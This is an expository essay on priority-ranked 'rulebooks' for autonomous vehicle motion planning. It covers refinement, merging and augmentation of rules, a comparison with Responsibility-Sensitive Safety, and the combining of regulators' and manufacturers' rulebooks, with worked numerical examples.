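At the opposite extreme is a rulebook with just two rules, *r* and *s*, of equal rank. Neither rule can offset the other, so *x* ≲ *y* holds exactly when

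*r*(*x*) ≤ *r*(*y*) and *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*y*),

which means that *x* is no worse on either rule. Two incomparable rules give the same result for the same reason. Economists and engineers know this comparison as Pareto dominance. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues emphasize that rulebooks include both Pareto dominance and the lexicographic order as special cases, along with everything in between. They give the example of a robot for which avoiding collisions comes before complying with regulations, while travel time and energy use remain unranked against each other.

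Wongpiromsarn writes that the usual weighted sums correspond to placing all the rules at equal rank, but this is only loosely true. Under equal rank alone, two trajectories are incomparable if each does better than the other on some rule. A weighted sum can rank them only because someone has also chosen the weights.

Equal rank and incomparability give the same result for two rules, but the distinction starts to matter when there is a third. In Wongpiromsarn's examples, staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank, while the safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable.

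Consider gentle steering, gentle braking and lane keeping, and suppose that the only strict priority anyone has stated is that lane keeping is more important than gentle braking. Two trajectories around a bend have the following scores:

| Trajectory | Lane keeping | Gentle braking | Gentle steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: stays in lane with a sharp turn of the wheel | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *y*: cuts across the line smoothly | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

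If gentle steering and gentle braking have equal rank, gentle steering also ranks below lane keeping. The better lane keeping of *x* then offsets its sharp steering, so *x* is strictly better than *y*. If gentle steering is incomparable with gentle braking and unranked against lane keeping, nothing offsets the sharp steering, so *x* and *y* are incomparable.

Equal rank affects the comparison only through these inherited priorities, because the definition of ≲ refers only to strictly more important rules. If the rulebook's writers had placed each comfort rule below lane keeping individually, trajectories would be ranked the same way whether the two comfort rules had equal rank or were incomparable. The choice would still matter for later changes to the rulebook, because incomparable rules can still be ranked against each other, while the relative priority of equally ranked rules has already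 been decided.

### Choosing between two collisions

Censi and colleagues also discuss a more contentious priority. The car is again moving too fast to stop before an obstacle, but now there is an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so swerving across the double line would also end in a collision. Their rulebook for this case has two collision rules. The more important one scores collisions that are the car's own fault, and the other scores collisions that a third party causes. With these priorities, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because it would be to blame for hitting the oncoming vehicle.

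They tested this idea in the experiment with the Renault Zoe, which could not stop before reaching two imaginary vehicles. The Zoe was driving on the left, as in Singapore. One vehicle was coming toward it in the Zoe's lane, against traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The score for a collision was the Zoe's expected speed at impact if it braked as hard as it was allowed to.

With a single rule that covered all collisions, the planner swerved the car into the opposite lane, where it hit the vehicle there. The swerving path was longer, which left more room to brake and lowered the impact speed. When the researchers split the rule in two and gave avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

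The paper does not give the impact speeds, but the figures it does give allow an estimate. The car starts at 9.5 m/s and the other vehicle approaches at 1 m/s, so the gap of about 12 meters closes at 10.5 m/s at first. If the car brakes at its limit of 3.5 m/s², the closing speed at impact is

√(10.5² − 2 × 3.5 × 12) ≈ 5.1 m/s,

of which the car itself contributes about 4.1 m/s. If the swerve adds a meter of braking distance, the car's speed at impact falls to about 3.4 m/s. The scores are then:

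| Trajectory | Single rule: any collision | At-fault collisions | Collisions caused by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Swerve | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

The single rule favors the swerve by 0.7 m/s. With separate rules, the score for at-fault collisions decides, and staying in lane wins.

The experiment shows that changing the priorities can change the car's behavior in an easily understood way, without any change to the planner. But it covers only one staged scene and doesn't address whether the new choice is right. The difference in speed here is small, and many people would probably agree that the car shouldn't swerve into a vehicle that is driving correctly. But the priority also applies when the difference is large, so a 15 m/s collision caused by someone else would rank as better than a 0.5 m/s collision that is the car's fault.

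One could try to prevent this by placing a rule about harm to people above both collision rules, which fits the authors' view that human safety comes first. If that rule measured harm by impact speed, the car in the experiment would swerve again, because swerving leads to the slower crash. Fault would matter only between trajectories that cause exactly the same harm. A strict ranking has to put either harm or fault first, so it can't give some weight to each.

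### Comparison with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Censi and colleagues write that their liability example "fully captures the concept" of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This is a mathematical model of careful driving, from researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, that defines the distances a car must keep and how it must respond when a distance becomes unsafe, so that it never causes an accident. The model's creators, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, base it on five common-sense rules:

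- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The two collision rules capture the last of these well. Suppose another driver is about to hit the car. If the car can swerve into an empty lane, the swerve scores zero on both rules and is the better choice. If the swerve would cause a different accident, not swerving ranks higher under the at-fault rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly require a car to take evasive action when another driver fails to respond properly, but only if the maneuver respects the car's duties toward everyone else.

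The other four rules concern driving before any collision, and a rulebook that scores only collisions doesn't cover them. The first, for example, becomes a formula for the minimum distance between two cars. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind first takes some time to react, possibly still accelerating, and then brakes more gently. Suppose that both are traveling at 15 m/s. The rear car reacts in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 meters while reacting and 32 meters while braking, and the front car covers about 14.1 meters, so the minimum distance is

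7.75 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 meters.

A car that follows at 10 meters and does not brake violates the model even if the trip ends without a collision. Both collision rules would give that trip a perfect score of zero.

Censi and colleagues also don't define fault in the example, but a rule needs a definition to score a collision as the car's own fault or someone else's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues devote most of their work to defining fault. In their model, a road user is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response once the situation had become dangerous. They specify that response for cars in the same lane, oncoming traffic, junctions, pedestrians and vehicles hidden from view.

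Some cases also don't fit neatly into two categories under their definitions. Suppose a car follows another at a proper distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, which the following car then hits. The following car was entitled to assume that the driver in front would respond properly to anything ahead. The driver who swerved was not involved in the collision, so it is unclear whether anyone is responsible. A rule for collisions "caused by a third party" might not cover this one, but the lower rule in Censi and colleagues' diagram does, because it is simply "no collisions".

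Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, no collisions occur if all road users make the proper responses. The two-rule example has no such theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along the lane with a computer theorem prover. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise describes the model as leading to zero accidents if all cars followed it, and interprets it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. The two-rule example only sets priorities among collisions, so it does not oblige a car to avoid aggressive driving before a crash.

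When no evasive maneuver can prevent the collision, the duty to take one no longer applies, and the model doesn't rank the crashes that are still possible. The rulebook still ranks them, first by fault and then by impact speed.

The claim is therefore too strong for the example, which reproduces the model's priority on not causing accidents but not the rest of the model. It would be more defensible for rulebooks in general. Any score can serve as a rule, so someone could write a rule for each duty in the model and rank these rules above all others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the duties so that those toward one car never conflict with those toward another. With this ranking, whenever an available trajectory fulfills all the duties, every optimal trajectory would too. If all road users drove that way, the proof that no collisions occur would apply.

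## Settling priorities and merging rules

In the obstacle example, the rulebook left two trajectories optimal. Trajectory *b* stays in its lane but passes too close to the obstacle, while *c* crosses the lane boundary to leave enough room. Someone has to choose between them before the car's behavior is predictable. Ideally, that choice would preserve all the other rankings, including the ranking of getting stuck behind the obstacle as worst. Censi and colleagues call this kind of change a refinement. With a fixed set of rules, a rulebook can be refined in two ways, by adding priorities or by merging rules.

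Let ≲₁ be the order that the old rulebook induces on trajectories, and ≲₂ the order that the new one induces. The new order refines the old one if, for all trajectories *x* and *y*:

- *x* ≲₁ *y* implies *x* ≲₂ *y*, and
- *x* <₁ *y* implies *x* <₂ *y*.

The first condition alone would be too weak, because an order in which all trajectories tie satisfies it but discards every preference. Together, the two conditions preserve every strict preference and every tie. Only incomparable pairs can change, to a tie or to a strict preference in either direction.

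Censi and colleagues also define a "strict refinement", which has to meet only the second condition, so it may break ties. The subscripts in this definition (Definition 18) are confusing because it calls rulebook 1 a refinement of rulebook 2 but requires order 2 to refine order 1. The theorem that follows uses the sensible direction, in which the new rulebook refines the old one if it keeps every strict preference of the old one. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) also defines refinement in this direction.

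Refining a rulebook can remove optimal trajectories but never add any. If a trajectory was not optimal before, some available trajectory was strictly better than it, and still is after the refinement. A car that follows the refined rulebook therefore always chooses a trajectory that was optimal under the original.

This lets a regulator set some priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Konstantin Slutsky, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to humans or property first. The law doesn't rank staying in the lane against staying away from the curb, so each manufacturer can rank those two, provided that both stay below avoiding harm. Two manufacturers may choose opposite rankings, so their cars may behave differently in the same situation even though both rulebooks refine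 the law. If other road users need cars to behave alike, the law has to rank those two rules too.

Lercher and colleagues apply the same idea to ships. The international collision regulations put avoiding collisions first, but they define duties between pairs of vessels. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn to starboard for another crossing its path, and the regulations don't rank these duties. Each operator may privately set such priorities and add its own aims. The researchers look for equilibria, combinations of maneuvers in which no ship could do strictly better by changing only its own. Refining the ships' priorities can only remove equilibria, so private aims can select among lawful outcomes but can't make an unlawful one stable. With several ships, however, refinement may leave no equilibrium at all, whereas a single planner with a finite list of options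 always keeps at least one optimal trajectory.

### Ranking clearance against lane keeping

Priority refinement adds priority relations between existing rules and keeps all those already there. In the obstacle example, only clearance and lane keeping are unranked against each other. Ranking them gives two possible results:

| Added priority | Trajectories from best to worst | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
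| none | *b* before *a*; *c* before *d* before *a* | *b* and *c* |
| clearance < lane keeping | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* | *b* |
| lane keeping < clearance | *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* | *c* |

The original rulebook ranked four of the six pairs, and both refinements keep those rankings. They differ only on whether *b* is better than *c* and *d*.

Adding a priority between rules preserves earlier preferences between trajectories. Every rule that outranked another still does, so a better score on the higher rule still offsets a worse score on the lower one. The new priority can only add cases where one score offsets another.

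Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on the Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle to overtake, and changed nothing else in the rulebook. Lane keeping was again a yes/no rule, but they scored clearance by the measured shortfall in the gap. With lane keeping ranked higher, the planned path kept the whole car inside the lane and violated the clearance rule. With clearance ranked higher, the path crossed the lane boundary and left the required gap.

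The paper shows one planned path for each ranking and reports no measurements. The experiment confirms that swapping two priorities has the expected effect in a working planner, but a harder case would have been more informative. Under the clearance-first rulebook, the car would cross the line even if staying in the lane left it only a centimeter short of the required gap. The lane-first rulebook has the opposite fault, because the car would pass 5 centimeters from a parked van to avoid putting a wheel over the line.

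### Priorities that bring others with them

A single new priority can settle several pairs of rules, because a rule ranked above another also ranks above every rule below that one. In the five-rule example from the introduction to preorders, the two comfort rules, gentle steering and gentle braking, rank below lane keeping, and obstacle clearance is unranked against all three. Placing clearance above lane keeping also places it above both comfort rules. Placing it below lane keeping settles only that pair and leaves clearance unranked against the comfort rules.

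New priorities can also contradict existing ones. Suppose that someone wants path length to matter more than blockage in the obstacle example. The rulebook already says

path length < clearance < blockage,

so the new priority would close a circle. A preorder tolerates circles by treating all the rules in them as equal in rank, and here lane keeping would join the circle too. But with all four rules at equal rank, *a* and *b* become incomparable: *a* has the shorter path, and *b* no longer has a better score on a more important rule to offset it. The car would have lost its reason for not staying stuck. Censi and colleagues exclude such changes by requiring every strict priority to remain strict.

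Lercher and colleagues turn this into a procedure for regulators. They add the desired priorities to the existing ones, include any others that follow by transitivity, and check for a cycle. If there is no cycle, the result is the least restrictive refinement that contains the new priorities. If there is one, the priorities in it conflict, and the regulator has to give up at least one of them.

Some changes to a rulebook are not meant to be refinements. For example, Chang and colleagues let the priorities among groups of rules vary with the driving context. When a new context reverses a priority, the new rulebook can reverse earlier preferences, and none of these guarantees apply.

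### Merging two rules into one

Under a strict priority, any gain on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. A rule writer may want the car to cross the line for a large gain in clearance but not for a small one, and no ranking of the two rules can express that. The writer can express it by merging the two rules into a single rule whose score combines theirs. Censi and colleagues call this operation aggregation and allow it for rules of equal rank.

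The combined score has to meet two conditions, and both follow from what a refinement must preserve:

- It may depend only on the scores that it replaces. If two trajectories have the same score on every rule, they tie, and the tie has to survive. A combined score that also took account of something else, such as the time of day, could break it.
- It must rise strictly with each of those scores. Suppose that *x* has better clearance than *y* and the same score on every other rule. Then *x* is strictly better, so its combined score must be strictly lower.

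A weighted sum meets both conditions as long as every weight is positive. For the obstacle example, let the combined score be

*w* × clearance + lane keeping,

and put the new rule between path length and blockage. Trajectory *b* violates only clearance and *c* only lane keeping, each with a score of 1. The weight on clearance then decides between them:

| Weight *w* on clearance | Combined score of *b* | Combined score of *c* | Better |
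|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | *b* |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | *b*, because its path is shorter |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | *c* |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | *c* |

At equal weights, *b* and *c* tie on both the combined rule and blockage, so path length, the least important rule, decides between them. The complete order is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, the same as when lane keeping outranks clearance. Every weight up to 1 gives that order, and every weight above 1 gives *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. With yes/no scores, merging the rules can produce only the two orders that ranking them gave.

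Measured scores make more of a difference. In the overtaking experiment, crossing the line scores 1 however far the car goes over it, while the clearance score is the shortfall in meters. With a weight of 4 on clearance, staying in the lane with a shortfall of *s* meters scores 4*s*, and crossing far enough to leave full clearance scores 1. The car therefore stays in its lane if the shortfall there would be less than 25 centimeters and crosses if it would be more. Most drivers would find that more sensible than ranking either rule strictly above the other.

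The combined score doesn't have to be a sum of the original scores. Take the earlier car that is half a meter short of the required clearance at the edge of its lane. If it moves *t* meters over the line, up to half a meter, its lane violation is *t* and its clearance violation is 0.5 − *t*. A weighted sum of these still sends the car to one end of the range, unless the weights are equal and every position ties. Adding the squares instead gives

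(0.5 − *t*)² + *t*²,

which is smallest at *t* = 0.25, so the car splits the difference. If the clearance term counts four times as much, the best position is 40 centimeters over the line.

The choice of units makes no difference while two rules are separate, but it matters once they are merged into one formula. Changing clearance from meters to centimeters, while leaving the lane-keeping score in meters, multiplies clearance's influence by 100. A unit chosen for convenience therefore affects how the car trades clearance against lane keeping, and a regulator who wants to understand that tradeoff has to read the formula as well as the priorities.

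Lercher and colleagues therefore keep merging out of the law. In their framework, legal rules with no stated priority stay separate, so a gain on one can't compensate for a loss on another. Operators may merge such rules privately, and the result is still a refinement of the law. This division is reasonable, but it legally allows an operator to trade one of these rules against another at any rate, even an extreme one.

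### Why the maximum fails

Taking the larger of two scores might look like a cautious way to combine them, but it breaks the second condition. Consider a fifth trajectory, *e*, a halfhearted swerve that crosses the lane boundary and still passes too close to the obstacle. Suppose that its path is slightly shorter than that of *c*:

| Trajectory | Clearance | Lane keeping | Path length | Maximum | Sum |
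|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*: crosses and leaves enough room | 0 | 1 | 62 m | 1 | 1 |
| *e*: crosses and still passes too close | 1 | 1 | 60 m | 1 | 2 |

Under the original rulebook, *c* is strictly better than *e* because its better clearance outweighs its longer path. The maximum gives both a score of 1, so *e* now ranks higher because its path is shorter, which reverses the original preference. Once a car has violated one of the merged rules, the maximum gives it no reason to avoid an equal or smaller violation of the other.

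Multiplying the scores is worse still. Trajectory *b* would get 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a trajectory that violates neither rule. A rule writer who likes the emphasis on the larger violation can keep it by adding a small share of the sum, as in

maximum + 0.01 × sum.

This rises strictly with both scores and gives *c* 1.01 and *e* 1.02.

Censi and colleagues require the combined score to rise strictly only for combinations of scores that can occur. None of the four original trajectories breaks both rules, so the maximum would meet this requirement if they were the only possibilities, but it fails once *e* is available. A formula checked in only a few scenarios may therefore fail in another, so it is safer to require that it rise strictly for all combinations of scores, including those that seem unable to occur.

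### Changing lanes near an intersection

Censi and colleagues tested a merged rule in another experiment with the Zoe, this time in left-hand traffic. The car had to move into the left lane before turning left at an intersection, but a stationary vehicle prevented it from changing lanes at an appropriate distance from the intersection.

One rule penalized a late lane change. Its score was the amount by which the distance from the intersection, measured where the car crossed the lane boundary, fell short of a threshold. The other rule penalized turning, by adding up how far the car's heading departed from the normal direction of each lane. The researchers gave the rules equal rank and merged them as

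late lane change + *c* × turning,

where *c* is a fixed weight. They placed the merged rule below blockage.

The planner chose one path with *c* = 0 and a different one with a positive *c*, whose value the paper doesn't give. Invented numbers can illustrate how the weight works. Suppose a sharp lane change scores 12 for lateness and 2 for turning, while a gentler one scores 16 and 1. The totals are 12 + 2*c* and 16 + *c*, so the sharp change is better if *c* is below 4 and the gentler one if *c* is above 4.

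The experiment shows that the turning rule affects the path, which is a weaker result than it first appears. With *c* = 0, the formula ignores turning, so it doesn't rise strictly with both scores and is not a valid way to merge the rules under the paper's definition, which requires *c* to be positive. The experiment therefore compares a planner that has the turning rule with one that lacks it. Comparing two different positive weights would have better tested how finely a merged rule can adjust the car's behavior.

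### The general theorem

Priority refinement and merging are both instances of a more general result, which Censi and colleagues prove as Theorem 27. It concerns a map that assigns each rule of an old rulebook to a rule of a new one. The new order on trajectories refines the old one if the map has these properties:

- Every new rule comes from at least one old rule.
- Priorities survive: if *s* was at least as important as *r*, the same holds for the rules that replace them, and strict priorities stay strict.
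- The score of each new rule depends only on the old rules assigned to it and rises strictly with each of their scores.

A map with the first property is surjective, and the paper calls a map with the other two an embedding. In priority refinement, the map sends each rule to itself, and only the priorities change. In merging, the map sends two or more rules to the same new rule.

The proof resembles the one that showed the ranking of trajectories to be consistent. Suppose that *x* was at least as good as *y* under the old rulebook but scores worse on some new rule *u*. The task is to find a more important new rule on which *x* scores better:

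1. Since *x* is worse on *u*, it must be worse on at least one of the old rules that went into *u*. The old rulebook therefore contains a more important rule, *r*₁, on which *x* is better.
2. Let *u*₁ be the new rule that *r*₁ went into. It ranks above *u*, because strict priorities stay strict. If *x* is better on *u*₁, the search is over.
3. If *x* is not better on *u*₁, something else that went into *u*₁ must have cancelled its advantage on *r*₁. So *x* is worse on another old rule in *u*₁, and the old rulebook again supplies a more important rule on which *x* is better. The search continues from there.

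Each round of the search reaches a strictly more important new rule, and there are finitely many new rules, so the search must end at one on which *x* is better. The same argument shows that a strict preference can't become a tie. If *x* was strictly better than *y*, it scored better on at least one old rule, and a search starting from that rule ends at a new rule on which *x* also scores better.

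Because of the theorem, rule writers only have to check the rules, their priorities and the formulas for combining scores, rather than every trajectory. Censi and colleagues prove that a merge of merges is itself a valid merge, so rule writers can work in stages. For example, they can merge left and right clearance first, then merge the result with front clearance. The theorem doesn't cover adding a rule that replaces none of the old ones, and adding one can change existing preferences.

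### Rules of different or unknown rank

The theorem doesn't allow merging a more important rule with a less important one. Strict priorities must stay strict, so the merged rule would have to be strictly more important than itself, which is impossible.

In the obstacle example, clearance outranks path length. Suppose one trajectory leaves full clearance on a 60-meter path, another falls 10 centimeters short on a 55-meter path, and they score equally on the other rules. Under the rulebook, the longer path ranks higher. If someone merges the two rules into *w* × clearance shortfall + path length, both in meters, the totals are 60 and 0.1*w* + 55, so *w* must be more than 50 to keep that ranking. For a shortfall of 1 centimeter, *w* must be more than 500, and for 1 millimeter, more than 5,000. No weight is large enough for every shortfall, although a large one can preserve the priority when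 the scores come in fixed steps and path lengths vary within a limited range.

Incomparable rules don't have this problem. Before merging clearance and lane keeping, the rule writer can give them equal rank by adding a priority in each direction. This is a legitimate priority refinement because it destroys no strict priority. There was none between the two rules, and destroying one elsewhere would require a chain of old priorities leading from one of the two rules to the other, which would have made them comparable. Lercher and colleagues, whose rankings don't allow equal rank, prove directly that merging two incomparable rules gives a refinement.

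The merged rule inherits the priorities of both rules, which can have side effects. The obstacle example has none, because clearance and lane keeping already rank above path length and below blockage. In the five-rule example, merging clearance and lane keeping also puts clearance above comfort, so a car may now brake hard to gain a few centimeters of room. The original rulebook did not rank clearance against comfort, and a rule writer who wants to keep it that way has to leave clearance and lane keeping separate.

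Giving rules equal rank without merging them only partly settles the priorities. Xiao and colleagues put every rule into a class of equal rank and number the classes from least to most important, so no two rules are incomparable. In one of their examples, two trajectories each break a rule in the same class and none in a higher one, so the class numbers alone can't rank one trajectory above the other. Someone still has to decide how much of one violation equals a given amount of the other.

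## Adding rules and combining rulebooks

Adding priorities and merging rules both work with a rulebook's existing rules. Eventually someone will want to add a new rule, perhaps because a city has opened bus lanes. Censi and colleagues call this "a very destructive operation", since a new rule can overturn rankings that everyone had agreed on. How much it overturns depends on its place in the priority order.

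Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, next to an empty bus lane. The rulebook has two rules, travel time < clearance, and the car has three options:

| Trajectory | Clearance violation | Travel time | Distance in the bus lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour through the bus lane | 0 m | 20 s | 50 m |
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 m | 60 s | 0 m |
| Squeeze past the van | 0.4 m | 20 s | 0 m |

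The detour ranks first, because it beats waiting on travel time and squeezing past on clearance. Waiting comes second. Now the city adds a rule whose score is the distance driven in the bus lane:

| Place of the new rule | Detour and wait | Detour and squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | detour better | detour better |
| Above both old rules | wait better | squeeze better |
| Between clearance and travel time | wait better | detour better |
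| Unranked against both | incomparable | incomparable |
| Below both old rules | detour better | detour better |

If the new rule ranks highest, it overrides all the others, and the car would pass the van 40 centimeters too close rather than use an empty bus lane. If the new rule ranks between clearance and time, it can reverse only the preferences that clearance doesn't decide. The detour and the wait both leave full clearance, so the car now compares their distances in the bus lane (50 meters against 0) before their times (20 seconds against 60), and it prefers to wait.

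A rule that ranks above nothing might seem harmless, but leaving the bus-lane rule unranked also destroys both preferences for the detour. Later changes can then reverse them. Suppose someone gives the new rule equal rank with travel time and merges the two as

travel time + *w* × distance in the bus lane.

The detour scores 20 + 50*w* and the wait scores 60, so waiting is better if *w* is above 0.8 seconds per meter. Merging is a legitimate refinement of the enlarged rulebook, but the city had already removed the original preference by adding the rule.

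Some rules can be added anywhere in a rulebook without changing which trajectory the car prefers. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), which compares British and American traffic rules, includes the British requirement for number plates at both ends of a vehicle. A car has the same plates on every trajectory open to it, so this rule never affects the choice. A new rule can overturn a preference between two trajectories only if they score differently on it.

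### What a rule at the bottom preserves

Augmentation means adding a rule ranked below all the existing ones. In the example, it keeps all three original preferences. Censi and colleagues prove in Theorem 29 that, in general, if *x* was strictly better than *y* before augmentation, it still is afterward.

Augmentation can break ties. For example, a second detour might take 20 seconds and leave full clearance, but return to the ordinary lane after 30 meters. It would tie with the first detour under the old rules and rank higher once the bus-lane rule is added. Augmentation is therefore only a strict refinement, the weaker of the two kinds.

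To prove the theorem, suppose that *x* was strictly better than *y*. For every rule on which *x* scores worse, there has to be a more important one on which it scores better:

- If *x* scores worse on an old rule, the old rulebook already contained a more important rule that makes up for it, and that rule is still there.
- If *x* scores worse on the new rule, any old rule on which *x* scores better will do, because all the old rules rank above the new one. There must be at least one, or *x* would not have been strictly better.

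So *x* is still at least as good as *y*. The two cannot tie, because they have different scores on an old rule.

Incomparable pairs also stay incomparable, since a rule at the bottom can't offset anything above it. Augmentation changes only ties, so it complements priority refinement, which changes only incomparable pairs. In the earlier obstacle example, adding rules at the bottom would never settle whether the car should pass too close or cross the lane boundary.

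The named operation adds a single rule, but Theorem 29 also covers adding several. The new rules can have any priorities among themselves, as long as each ranks below all the old rules. Lercher and colleagues state this case explicitly, appending one set of ranked rules below another.

The guarantee is strong because a rule at the bottom matters only when two trajectories have exactly the same score on every other rule. Trajectories often tie on clearance rules, since every trajectory that leaves enough room scores zero, but they rarely tie on travel time or path length. A rule below either of those will therefore almost never affect the car's behavior.

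### An international rulebook

Traffic regulations have a lot in common across countries, so Censi and colleagues propose an "international rulebook" of rules that are valid everywhere. Regional rulebooks would extend it with local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, which would avoid starting again in each country. Xiao and colleagues adopt the same idea, and Aptiv advertised it as a way to expand to new countries without rewriting or retraining the decision-making software.

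It is harder than it sounds, because a local traffic rule usually belongs above comfort and progress. The comparison of British and American rules includes turning at a red light, which Britain prohibits and the American rules allow. Suppose that the international rulebook is

travel time < no collisions,

and that a car reaches a red light at an empty junction. Turning at once takes 5 seconds and waiting takes 40, so turning is better. If Britain adds its ban at the bottom, turning is still better, and the car will run the light to save 35 seconds. If Britain puts the ban above travel time, the car waits, as the law requires, but the local rule has now reversed a preference of the international rulebook.

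The mistake was to include travel time in the international rulebook. If that rulebook contains only the top layer, no collisions, each country can build downward from it:

- Britain: travel time < no turning at a red light < no collisions
- United States: travel time < no collisions

Every step adds a rule at the bottom, so Theorem 29 applies to each one. At the empty junction, turning and waiting tie under the international rulebook, and the two countries' rulebooks break the tie in opposite ways. If turning would hit a cyclist, waiting is better under the international rulebook and therefore in both countries.

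This arrangement restricts what the international rulebook can contain. Rules score only violations, so a country can add a ban but not a permission. If the international rulebook banned turning at a red light, no lower-priority American rule could lift the ban. The shared layers must also leave some trajectories tied so that local law can decide between them. If a shared rule scored every trajectory by its distance from the nearest pedestrian, trajectories would almost never tie, and the rules below it would rarely affect the choice. Lercher and colleagues avoid this by giving all behavior that complies with a legal rule the same score on that rule.

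Not every local difference needs a new rule. Chang and colleagues write their rule about the wrong side of the road in terms of "correct" and "incorrect" areas, which the software can look up for each place, so the same rule works in London and Boston with the same priority.

Lercher and colleagues suggest a different order, with generally applicable rules below those of a particular jurisdiction. Augmentation protects only the upper set, so local law is preserved and overrides the general rules. That may suit general rules about courtesy, but if the general rules included collision avoidance, a local rule about bus lanes would outrank it. A workable rulebook probably needs shared safety rules at the top, local traffic law below them, and comfort and progress at the bottom.

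Regulators may later want more detail in the top layers, where they can't safely insert new rules. Lercher and colleagues offer a partial solution in which regulators rank general concerns, such as avoiding collisions. In each situation, there is then a separate rule under each concern for every other road user or robot involved. Rules under the same concern start out unranked against each other. A regulator can split the collision concern into collisions with more vulnerable robots and collisions with less vulnerable ones, and rank the first above the second. This keeps all strict preferences because it only ranks collision rules that already existed.

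The new categories must cover everything the old one did. If a regulator split collisions into those with pedestrians and those with cars, the rule about hitting cyclists would belong to neither and drop out of the ranking.

Splitting a single rule may not refine a rulebook, because it can reverse a strict preference. When the researchers split the Renault Zoe's collision rule according to fault, they reversed the rulebook's strict preference for swerving.

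### Two rulebooks with authority

A car may also have to obey two rulebooks at once, for example one from a national regulator and one from a city. Censi and colleagues define no general way to merge them, but their definitions let us work out the result of the most obvious method, which is to take the union. The union contains all the rules and priority relations from both rulebooks, plus any relations that follow by transitivity.

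Suppose that two authorities have both settled the obstacle example, but in opposite ways:

- First authority: path length < clearance < lane keeping < blockage
- Second authority: path length < lane keeping < clearance < blockage

The union contains both "lane keeping is at least as important as clearance" and the reverse, so the two rules have equal rank. Under the first rulebook, staying in the lane and passing too close (*b*) was better than crossing the boundary (*c*), while under the second, *c* was better. In the union, *b* and *c* are incomparable, as they were before either authority ranked the two rules.

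The damage can spread to matters that nobody disputes. Suppose the authorities agree that lane keeping is more important than comfort, but one puts clearance above both rules and the other puts it below both:

- First authority: comfort < lane keeping < clearance
- Second authority: clearance < comfort < lane keeping

Clearance now links the top of one ranking to the bottom of the other, and all three rules end up with equal rank. Take two trajectories with the same clearance:

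| Trajectory | Lane violation | Braking beyond the comfortable level |
|---|---|---|
| *x*: stays in lane and brakes hard | 0 m | 2 m/s² |
| *y*: crosses the line smoothly | 0.4 m | 0 m/s² |

Both authorities rank *x* first, yet the union makes *x* and *y* incomparable. It would be better here to keep only the priority the two rulebooks share, comfort < lane keeping, and leave clearance unranked. The result still ranks *x* above *y*, and each authority's rulebook refines it.

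If any combination of scores can occur, the union preserves all the strict preferences of both rulebooks only under two conditions:

- Every strict priority in either rulebook stays strict in the union.
- Any rule that appears in only one of the rulebooks ranks, in the union, below every rule of the other.

When both rulebooks contain the same rules, only the first condition matters, and the union is a priority refinement of each. When one rulebook has extra rules, the second condition makes those rules an augmentation of the other rulebook.

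The second condition can't hold if each rulebook has a rule that the other lacks, because each of those rules would have to rank below the other. Suppose that only the national rulebook has a clearance rule and only the city's has a noise rule. If *x* leaves more room, *y* is quieter, and they score equally on everything else, then no merged rulebook can keep both the national rulebook's strict preference for *x* and the city's strict preference for *y*.

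Later research has added ways to combine rulebooks, but none of the works discussed here defines how to merge two rulebooks of equal standing. Chang and colleagues place small rulebooks inside ranked groups, which settles the priorities between groups in advance. Lercher and colleagues come closest, because their procedure for adding priorities would also work on two rankings of the same concerns. When the rankings conflict, their procedure reports a cycle and leaves the regulator to resolve it, whereas the union would give the conflicting rules equal rank without flagging the problem. Reporting the cycle is safer, because an unresolved dispute recorded as equal rank may look like a considered decision.

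The authorities could also agree that one of them takes precedence and place the other's rulebook below. The car would then consult the lower rulebook only when trajectories tie on every rule in the higher one, so the lower copy of any shared rule would have no effect. The lower authority would therefore have no influence over the priorities among shared rules, and its additional rules would only break ties.

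### Regulators and manufacturers

Censi and colleagues propose that public regulation set the safety and liability priorities and that manufacturers decide the rest. They write that the public choices "should not be up to engineers". This proposal fits the only arrangement in which both rulebooks keep their strict preferences. Each manufacturer's rulebook would contain the public one, so the two would not need to be reconciled as long as the manufacturer put its own rules at the bottom and reversed no public priority.

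Aptiv described a similar split, in which each manufacturer would have its own "driving style" but all cars would follow an agreed set of prioritized principles. The company offered its structure to public officials as a guide for regulation. In Wongpiromsarn's version, the regulator's rulebook could be used to judge drives afterward, when everyone's movements are known, and the designer would add to each rule a way to handle uncertainty during planning.

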